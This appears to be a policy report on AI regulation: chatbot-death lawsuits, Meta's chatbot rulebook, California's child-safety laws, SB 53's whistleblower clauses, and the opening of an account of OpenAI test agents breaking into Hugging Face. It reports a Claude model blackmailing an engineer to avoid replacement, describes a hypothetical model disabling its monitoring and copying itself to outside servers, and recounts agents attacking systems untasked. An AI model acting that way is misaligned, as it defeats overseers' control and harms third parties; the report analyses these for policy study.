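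The Raine case is now one of many. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI so that one judge could handle their common questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a breakdown of eight of them from the plaintiffs' motion. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agreed, the strict liability claims would be removed from all these cases.

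Other suits concern people killed by chatbot users. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a case over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the ruling addressed only whether this suit could run alongside another about the mother's death. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had fed Soelberg's delusions, as his estate alleges.

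The coordinated group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a report by the local news site The San Francisco Focal. One of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose son Mathias died in Lebanon at 15. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published the same day, still treats as an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

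### The companies' own records

The most damaging document in this episode came from Meta, which neither the Setzer nor the Raine family had sued. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) carries the Reuters report. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child, though they forbade it to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

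Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. It said the passages were erroneous and contrary to its policies, and that its enforcement had been inconsistent. It declined to release the revised version. Meta's claim that the passages were errors is hard to reconcile with the document's approval by so many departments. Still, the document shows what Meta permitted, which is slightly different from showing that Meta knew of an injury and hid it.

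The same day it reported on the rulebook, Reuters published a second article, about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey with cognitive impairment. He fell on his way to meet a Meta chatbot persona that had assured him it was a real woman, and later died. The rules on children had nothing to do with his case.

Litigation produced records that more closely fit the definition of a damning document. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in his case against the company. In some, child-safety staff objected to romantic chatbots that involved minors. Others indicated that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had resisted tighter limits. Meta responded that the state had selected documents to give a false picture.

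The evidence against OpenAI consists mostly of chat logs and published guidelines. The Raines allege that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. In October 2025 they added a claim that OpenAI had loosened its instructions before he died. OpenAI instructed the model in 2022 to refuse to discuss self-harm, and in May 2024 to stay in the conversation. The change is on record, but the family's explanation, that OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged, is an allegation. There are also clinical reasons for not cutting off a person in distress.

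OpenAI initially filed much of the chat history under seal and later noted that the Raine family wanted only a select portion to remain sealed (OpenAI, 2025). A trial would probably reveal more, including what employees wrote to one another about these risks. Character.AI settled the Setzer case, so it will not go to trial.

The mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 raised the question of what a company should do when it sees a danger in a user's conversations. In June 2025, OpenAI had flagged and closed an account belonging to the person later named as the shooter, but it did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that Altman apologised to the town for not alerting law enforcement.

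Jason Kwon has spoken of OpenAI's "original referral decision", which implies that someone considered reporting to the police. OpenAI and the victims' lawyers dispute what the staff advised at the time, and no public record settles it. For the four conditions, the confirmed facts are that OpenAI had a warning and has apologized for not passing it on. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, reports that in November OpenAI told the court it should not have the duty that psychotherapists have to warn of a patient's credible threats.

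### From the Senate hearing to Adam's Law

Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on crime, responded to the Meta rulebook within a day. In a letter to Zuckerberg dated 15 August, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he announced an investigation and gave Meta until 19 September to hand over every draft of the rules and the names of those who had approved them. Markey (2025), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked Meta to bar minors from its chatbots until it could show that the chatbots were safe.

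On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children, and how they make money from them. The commission used section 6(b) of its founding act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of anything. It also has general power over unfair and deceptive business practices, but no specific power over chatbots.

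The companies began to change their products while officials were still gathering information. Hawley's subcommittee heard testimony from Garcia and Matthew Raine on 16 September. The same day, Altman announced that OpenAI would try to estimate users' ages and treat minors differently, and the company introduced parental controls before the end of the month.

California was quicker to legislate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, the state's first law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025, less than seven weeks after the Raines sued. The law lets anyone harmed by a violation sue, and from July 2027 it requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Hours after signing it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred minors from using chatbots unless companies could ensure the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation.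 Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) mentions both decisions in its account of the laws that followed a year later.

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed 13 bills on children and technology, two of which directly concern chatbots. SB 1119 is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose mother spoke at the signing. SB 867 bans toys with built-in companion chatbots for four years. It followed reports of talking toys that had discussed sexual subjects and dangerous objects with children. One of those toys, a bear made by FoloToy, had run on an OpenAI model, and OpenAI cut off the toymaker's access in November 2025.

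| Law | Signed | Whom it binds | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | 13 October 2025 | Operators of companion chatbots | Tell users that they are talking to a machine; follow a protocol when users mention suicide; give known minors regular reminders and keep sexual material from them |
| SB 1119 | 10 September 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots that children use | Independent child-safety audits, annual risk assessments, crisis protocols, parental controls |
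| SB 867 | 10 September 2026 | Makers and sellers of toys for under-16s | No companion chatbots in toys for four years |

Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) calls SB 1119 the first American law to require independent child-safety audits. The law also sets time limits for young users and restricts the advertising they see, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that in some cases operators must tell parents when a child has threatened self-harm. OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

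Adam Raine's death clearly shaped SB 1119, which legislators named after him. The deaths' influence on SB 243 is less clear. Its author, Steve Padilla, had introduced it in January 2025, before Adam died, and Garcia had campaigned for it. The bill was already well advanced when the Raine suit was filed and the Meta rulebook came to light, much as Congress already had a drug bill pending when the elixir deaths occurred. New York had also put rules on AI companions into its state budget in May 2025.

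Legislators had also been fighting social media companies over children for years. Most of the 13 bills of September 2026 concerned social media or privacy, and a month earlier Meta had agreed to settle the states' claims that it had designed its platforms to addict children, reportedly for $17 billion to $18 billion. Lawmakers could add chatbots to their existing work on child safety. Laws against an AI danger without such a predecessor would probably have passed more slowly.

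State attorneys general have extended the same campaign to OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October with separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble those the states had just settled with Meta. California's attorney general has his own case against OpenAI, and the FTC's 2026 probe of the AI companies is wider than its study of companion chatbots.

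### The identifiable victim effect

Named victims appear at almost every step of this history, but that does not show that their stories moved the legislators. Psychologists have studied a related question, whether people do more to help one identified person than many people known only as a number. The evidence for this tendency, called the identifiable victim effect, is weaker than its fame suggests.

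Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) ran the best-known experiments, in *Sympathy and Callousness*. They paid people five dollars to complete a survey and then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some participants read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, while others read figures about hunger among millions of people in several African countries. The first group gave $2.83 on average and the second gave $1.17.

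Two further results suggest that better information does not make people more generous. When the researchers first explained the effect to participants, gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, and gifts in response to the figures stayed about the same, at $1.26. In a separate experiment, people who saw only Rokia's story gave $2.38, while people who saw the story and the statistics together gave $1.43. Thinking about numbers seemed to reduce sympathy for Rokia without increasing sympathy for the millions.

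Later work found much smaller effects. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, pooled 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05, which accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in how much people help. The effect was larger under some conditions, such as when the victim was a single child in poverty shown in a photograph. Outside the laboratory, Lesner and Rasmussen (2014) sent fundraising letters to 25,797 of a charity's previous donors. A letter about one identified victim did not raise significantly more than a letter about statistical victims.

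Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, then repeated the 2007 design with about a thousand participants. They found practically no difference between the two kinds of victim, with the kind of victim explaining a 0.000 share of the variation (upper bound 0.003). They also reanalysed the studies that Lee and Feeley had pooled and found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. Their participants made hypothetical donations, and people may be more even-handed with imaginary money, but the field experiment used real donations and its results point the same way.

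None of these studies measured support for a law or legislators' votes, but the nearest evidence on regulation, from Culpepper and Lee's experiments, points to the same conclusion. A moving case may therefore not be enough to produce a law on frontier AI. The families in the chatbot cases had advantages that have little to do with readers' sympathy. They had standing to sue, and their chat logs supplied evidence that no regulator had asked for. They could also testify before Congress and return to Sacramento until a bill passed.

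In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's about 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company could not say how many of them ChatGPT had helped and how many it had harmed. Legislators could examine a few individual cases message by message, and they may have relied on those cases for that reason as much as from compassion.

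### What the case means for frontier AI

All four conditions held at least in part. The harm was easy to grasp, since any parent can understand the danger of a chatbot that encourages a child's despair. Meta's records were as damning as those in many older scandals, although the best-known victims had used other companies' products. The victims had names and families, but the condition was only partly met because the cause of their deaths is in dispute. Authority was also partial, since courts, the FTC and state attorneys general could act under general law, but nobody had the power to approve or refuse a chatbot before release. These conditions led to a state law within a year of the first suit and a stricter one eleven months after that.

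The case also bears directly on frontier AI companies, since OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the defendants or the companies under inquiry. Adam Raine used a version of ChatGPT that ran on a general-purpose model, which many other customers used for work. But each incident harmed a single user or people near them, while SB 53 reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company could fully comply with Adam's Law and still release a model that helped someone build a weapon.

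People who see the child-safety laws as a foundation for broader regulation can point out that independent audits need auditors, standards and officials who read the reports, and that a state that has built these for one purpose can extend them to another. The FDA's growth after the 1938 Act is a fair precedent. If judges decide that a language model is a product, victims of a much larger accident could also use that ruling.

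Experience with chatbot laws carries over only partly to other AI risks. An auditor who checks age estimates and crisis referrals learns little about whether a model can break into a power company's network. The chatbot laws also leave much of the enforcement to lawsuits, with no specialist agency to build up expertise, and a product-liability ruling would help victims only after a disaster. California would still need evaluators with quite different skills. On 9 September 2026, the day before he signed Adam's Law, Newsom approved separate legislation on independent evaluation of AI, which Anthropic supported.

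The opposing view is that child safety takes attention from graver risks. Legislators have limited time, and a company that hopes to avoid limits on what it builds may find it convenient to back a chatbot law. OpenAI's support for SB 1119 fits this view, but a company facing dozens of suits over children also has reason to want clear rules. Attention to children may also leave out other chatbot users. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford worried that age limits would neglect vulnerable adults. Three of the five people who died in the plaintiffs' breakdown were adults, as was Wongbandue.

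Some evidence suggests that attention to one kind of AI risk does not reduce attention to the other. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks and no less worried about present harms. The experiments did not test whether present harms distract from catastrophic risks, and they studied the public, whereas in a legislature the scarce resource is legislators' attention. California's record is more relevant. Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before SB 243, and in 2026 he signed the bill on evaluators and Adam's Law a day apart, so the child-safety law did not displace the other bill in either year.

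Federal politics gives the diversion argument more support. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered his advisers to draft a law that would override state AI rules but leave state child-safety laws in place. He made no exception for laws on catastrophic risk. Politicians who oppose general regulation of AI can therefore support protection for children without giving up their position.

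## California's SB 53 and its whistleblower clauses

California first tried to regulate catastrophic AI risk in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down completely, to hire outside auditors and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have written guidance. If a model killed or injured people, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

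SB 1047 also protected whistleblowers. According to the digest on LegiPlex, employees could go to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whether or not the developer had broken any rule. The bill barred developers and their contractors and subcontractors from silencing or punishing these employees.

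Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger, and that a law based on them could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted evidence-based rules. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in Wiener's press release.

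### A law without a disaster

To keep a promise he made with the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for an alternative. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) presented its findings that June. With no AI disaster to study, the group looked at older industries. It concluded from the history of tobacco that companies should disclose their own risk research while officials can still use it.

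On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, a smaller AI bill, to require disclosures from the largest companies. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents the new text as applying the advice of the governor's working group to "trust, but verify". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

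The bill met almost none of the four conditions. It had no identifiable victims, because the deaths linked to chatbots fell outside its scope. No leaked paper showed a company hiding a danger large enough for the bill to cover, no state body had specific authority over such dangers, and the harm itself was a forecast. The evidence before legislators came mostly from experiments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a class at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic germs within an hour, and a test in which a Claude model threatened to blackmail an engineer after learning that engineers would soon replace it. Anthropic had published the blackmail result itself, so nobody needed to leak it. The committee's analyst added that experts disagree considerably about how dangerous such behaviour is.

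Two other things helped the bill pass. Newsom had publicly said he wanted a law, and he could hardly refuse one that drew on his own experts' report. SB 53 also required little that was new. Anthropic wrote to the committee that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and its main competitors already followed, and an early version passed the Senate 37 to 0. The drawback of passing the law so quietly was that few people outside Sacramento were paying attention when the companies asked for it to be less burdensome.

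### What the late amendments removed

Legislators rewrote much of SB 53 in the last weeks of the session, changing dozens of lines on whistleblowers between 2 and 5 September. The table compares the version the committee approved in the summer with the one Newsom signed.

| Subject | Before the amendments | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
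| Highest civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Revenue at which the fullest duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Power to change which companies the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | Reportable without physical harm | Reportable by the company only after death or injury |
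| Risk assessments of models that a company uses internally | Published | Confidential summary to the state |

The amendments also exempted false statements a company made reasonably and in good faith, and barred cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk. One change instead broadened the bill by lowering the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe. The threshold was more than 100 deaths in an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and it is more than 50 in the final law.

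The public record does not link any one amendment to any one company. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press, a local non-profit newsroom, that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the organisations involved. The newsroom asked the legislature for records and received only letters to committees. Wiener's staff did confirm that he had held talks with TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to industry lobbying in general. That is very likely right, given that the trade groups thanked Wiener in writing for the changes.

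The same trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, wanted further changes. All three groups argued that the state already had a strong whistleblower law for every industry and should not rewrite it for one. They said a law needs a clear line, such as a breach of a statute, because researchers working on something new will often disagree about what is dangerous. They also pointed out that a revenue threshold would miss small companies with powerful models, which had been one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047.

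### Who may report what

The whistleblower clauses are sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code. They depend on the rest of the act, because an employee who reports a breach of the act is reporting a breach of law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

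Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which applies to large developers.

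A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and death, injury or loss of property follows.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury as a result.
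- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Under section 1107.2, a fall in share value does not count toward the $1 billion.

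SB 53 uses its definition of a critical safety incident to determine who has the special protection, and its definition of a catastrophic risk to determine what those people may report when nobody has broken a law. Much of the public argument about SB 53 has confused the two definitions. Everyone else relies on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older clause that covers all industries and that SB 53 expressly leaves in force.

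| | Covered employees, section 1107.1 | Any employee, section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| May report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if it is legal; any breach of SB 53's rules for developers | A breach of any law, including SB 53 |
| May report to | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague able to investigate or correct the problem | Any government or law enforcement agency, a superior, a colleague able to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry |
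| Must have | Reasonable cause to believe it | Reasonable cause to believe it |
| Anonymous internal channel | Guaranteed at large developers | Uncertain |

Covered employees have the rights in both columns, neither of which includes the press. They may also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline, whose staff must keep a caller's identity confidential during their first review. The law does not define "federal authority", and according to both the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* and Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, it is unclear whether the term includes Congress. William Saunders, who signed the right-to-warn letter, testified before a Senate committee in September 2024. A covered employee who did the same today about a danger that broke no law could not be sure of protection.

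Only large developers must provide the internal channel. It must let covered employees report anonymously, update them monthly on the investigation, and share reports and responses with the company's officers and directors every quarter, except any director whom a report accuses. An employee can use the channel with a good-faith belief that the report shows a danger or a breach, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a stricter test. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee who honestly uses the channel on thin evidence, and whose name then leaks, may have no claim under the section if the company punishes her.

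The rules on proof favour the employee. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the much higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted in the same way for legitimate reasons. While the case continues, she can ask a judge for a temporary order, such as one that gives her back her job. The judge must consider how the retaliation may frighten her colleagues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court may make the developer pay her lawyers' fees.

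Lawyers disagree about whether a covered employee can also win damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) treats them as available, while Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) reads the act as limiting relief to court orders and legal fees. Section 1107.1 does not mention damages, but it makes its remedies cumulative with those in other state laws. The question matters most to a covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, since her report falls outside section 1102.5.

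The penalty for retaliation is also far smaller than the $1 million penalty for missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and breaches of a company's own framework. The Labor Commissioner can impose only the general penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A lawsuit and the resulting publicity are a more serious threat.

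SB 53 would have only partly changed OpenAI's old exit agreements. A frontier developer may no longer make a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting to the officials and colleagues the act lists. The act does not stop it from asking departing staff not to criticise it in public. The act also does not mention former employees, who were most of the named signatories of the right-to-warn letter, so a court might have to decide whether someone who speaks up after leaving is protected.

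### Four invented disclosures

The clauses are easier to judge when applied to particular people. The four below are invented, and all of them work in California.

The first is a safety researcher at a large developer. She finds that a model in internal use has switched off its own monitoring and started copies of itself on servers outside the company's control. She is clearly a covered employee. Evading the developer's control is one of the three listed kinds of conduct, but she also needs reasonable cause to believe that the escape could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. She can probably show this if the model is good at breaking into computer systems. If the copies sat idle, the company would argue that she had reported only a malfunction.

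An employee who learns that a model deceived its developer may be able to report a breach of the law as well as a danger to the public. If the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the company has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If it does not, she can report that breach regardless of how many people copies of the model might have hurt. She would be fairly secure taking either report to the attorney general or her manager, but SB 53 would not protect her if she took it to a journalist. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, also treats an employee who reports a model bypassing its safety controls as protected.

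Protection is less certain in another of CEB's examples, in which a security analyst reports that somebody is exploiting a released model to launch automated attacks on critical infrastructure. The act covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, however large the damage. The analyst's protection could therefore depend on how closely the attackers were supervising the model, which she is unlikely to know.

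The second invented employee is an engineer who adapts the same company's model for hospitals and discovers a fault in its advice on drug doses that could kill about 40 patients over a year. The whistleblower clauses do not cover him, for three reasons. His job does not cover the risk of critical safety incidents, his estimate falls short of the threshold, and a wrong dose is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. Even if he expected 400 deaths, they would occur in different hospitals on different days and so would not arise from a single incident. Transferring to the safety team would solve only the first problem. He is protected only if he can point to a law that the company is breaking, such as a rule on medical products. A nurse who reported the same fault as an unsafe condition in her hospital would not need to identify a broken law, because California's health care law protects staff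 and patients who report unsafe conditions.

The third is a tester at a small firm that the developer hired to probe a model before release. She finds that the model will give expert-level help with a nerve agent. This is the strongest of the four warnings, and both the kind of conduct and the likely number of victims fit the definition. But she does not work for the developer, so she is not a covered employee. The developer could end her firm's contract, and SB 53 does not stop it from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against her. A tester who had worked full time for one developer for years might persuade a court that she was really an employee. Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents to OES, but doing so gives them no protection against the consequences.

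The fourth sells subscriptions for the developer. The company has announced that outside experts tested its new model for weapons risks before release, and he has seen internal messages showing that the tests never took place. He is not a covered employee, but section 1102.5 protects any employee with reasonable cause to report a breach of law, and a materially false statement about managing catastrophic risk breaks SB 53. He may go to the attorney general, to OES or to his own manager. The company's best defense would be that whoever wrote the statement believed it and had good reason to, since the act excuses such mistakes. He might not be able to report anonymously inside the company, because the act guarantees an anonymous channel only to covered employees.

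The salesman who reports a misleading announcement therefore has stronger protection than the engineer who foresees 40 deaths or the tester who foresees thousands. This is because SB 53 requires companies to tell the truth about certain risks, and its whistleblower clauses work best for people who catch them failing to do so.

### Partial success or illusory protection

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, calls the clauses "only partial success". It gives them most credit for letting employees report a misleading safety statement or an ignored framework as a breach of law, as the four cases illustrate. Previously, no law required companies to make accurate safety statements or follow their frameworks. The institute also welcomes the fact that some employees may now report a danger that is legal. It criticises the clauses for leaving some people out, for their high threshold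 and for what happens after someone makes a report. OES has no clear power to make a company change its conduct. The attorney general has no clear mandate to step in where nobody has broken a law, and no federal agency has established jurisdiction over such risks.

The San Francisco Public Press argues that the act gives a misleading impression of broad protection. It says federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports any safety hazard. SB 53 protects fewer people for fewer reasons and, in the newsroom's view, only after harm has occurred. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, told the newsroom that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk would reach the threshold.

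The comparison with other industries is accurate, and it also weakens Wiener's description of the clauses as "a very bold new step", since other laws have protected reports about lawful hazards for years. The claim about timing is mistaken, because a catastrophic risk is by definition something that has not happened yet, and a covered employee may report the danger without waiting for a death. The claim would be correct if employees could report only critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm already done, but the clauses use that term only to define which employees are covered.

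Rosenberg's objection also overstates the burden, because the employee needs only reasonable cause, not proof. The objection still has some merit, because nobody has a reliable method for estimating how many people a new model might kill, and an employee who expects a company's lawyers to dispute her estimate may well keep quiet. The Institute for Law & AI shares this concern and notes that New York's general whistleblower law can cover a danger to even one person.

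Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower wording. He told the Public Press that protecting too many people would lead to more abuse, and that the sponsors took seriously the companies' fear of losing trade secrets. The concern about abuse has some merit. Once a dismissed employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must meet a demanding standard of proof, so employees who expect to be fired could try to protect themselves by filing a complaint.

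The argument that covering contractors would endanger trade secrets is weaker. The act protects reports to officials and colleagues, and it exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. A contractor who told the attorney general about a dangerous model would not be making the information public. Covering contractors would have added very little risk, and it would have protected testers at outside firms, who are often the first people to see what a new model can do.

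The more realistic defence is political: Newsom had already vetoed a bill with wider protection, and a law that covers some people is better than another veto. That explains why Wiener and the sponsors settled, but it does not show that they had to give up protection for contractors in particular. Nobody has published the negotiations, so outsiders cannot tell whether Newsom or the companies would have rejected the bill over that point. According to the Public Press, the governor's own experts had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees, so the act fell short of their advice on this point. The experts were more cautious about what people could report. In the passage that the Assembly committee quotes, they wrote only that policymakers "may consider" protecting reports on a broader range of activities than breaches of law.

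### The first year

Little is publicly known about how the clauses have worked since January 2026. California has not published how many reports covered employees have made, how many people have called the hotline about AI, or how many incidents companies have reported. No retaliation claim under section 1107.1 is publicly known. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment and released on 10 November, is the most detailed study of the act's implementation, but its summary gives no figures for any of these.

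The act accounts for most of this silence. OES and the attorney general do not have to produce their first annual reports until 1 January 2027. Until then nobody can obtain the underlying material by a records request, so outsiders cannot tell whether the hotline is unused or is handling cases in confidence. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers state government, noted before the act took effect that incident reports would go to legislators and the governor, possibly redacted, and never to the public.

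Some signs suggest that the system started slowly. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written for company lawyers early in the year, reported that OES had not yet released its official reporting system and was offering contact details in the meantime. The attorney general's office did announce that it was hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. The office will need one to judge whether technical warnings about models are correct.

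It was also unclear which companies the act covered. On 26 January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one, although Anthropic had told the legislature that it was one of the companies SB 53 would govern. The count was low because companies seldom publish how much computing they use, and the threshold includes any used to modify a model after its initial training. An employee may therefore need unpublished computing figures to know whether section 1107.1 protects her.

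The Carnegie study says that risks that were hypothetical when the act passed have since been documented, and that California should make sure it hears about enough serious incidents. The study is well informed but hardly neutral. Scott Singer, the lead writer, and Cuéllar had both worked on the 2025 report that Wiener based the bill on. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another of the writers now works at OES. The study's main argument for SB 53 is that it will generate evidence for later laws. After eleven months, the public had seen evidence from the companies' frameworks and model reports, but none from the parts of the act that rely on insiders.

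By then the incidents of 2026 had exposed a gap in the reporting rules, which did not require OpenAI to tell the state about its agents' attack on Hugging Face because nobody had been killed or injured. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, directed state agencies to recommend changes. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Newsom asked for outside safety evaluators at the companies, independent checks on their frameworks, a way to shut models down in an emergency, and a duty to report a wider range of incidents in which a company loses control of a model. Some of these measures had been in SB 1047, and legislators had removed independent audits from SB 53 a year earlier. In the same month as the order, Newsom signed the law on certifying independent evaluators.

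The agencies' recommendations appeared on 18 November. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) lists among them safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to an emergency. SB 53 passed in a quiet year and lost its audits in private bargaining, and the idea of audits returned only after public failures by the companies. That return is closer to the older pattern of exposure leading to regulation than the act's own history is.

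The attorney general's first report on covered employees is due in January 2027. It will combine the reports the office has reviewed and omit anything that could identify a person or reveal a company's secrets. It should at least show whether insiders are reporting outside their companies. It will not cover warnings that stayed inside a company, which under the act only the company's officers and directors must see.

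## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

Six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents are programs built on a language model that take many actions on a computer by themselves to finish a task. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone. California officials later concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

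### From the first signs to the August reports

OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a set of problems that measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. To see the models' full ability, it had left out some of the safeguards that its public products have. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without access to the internet.

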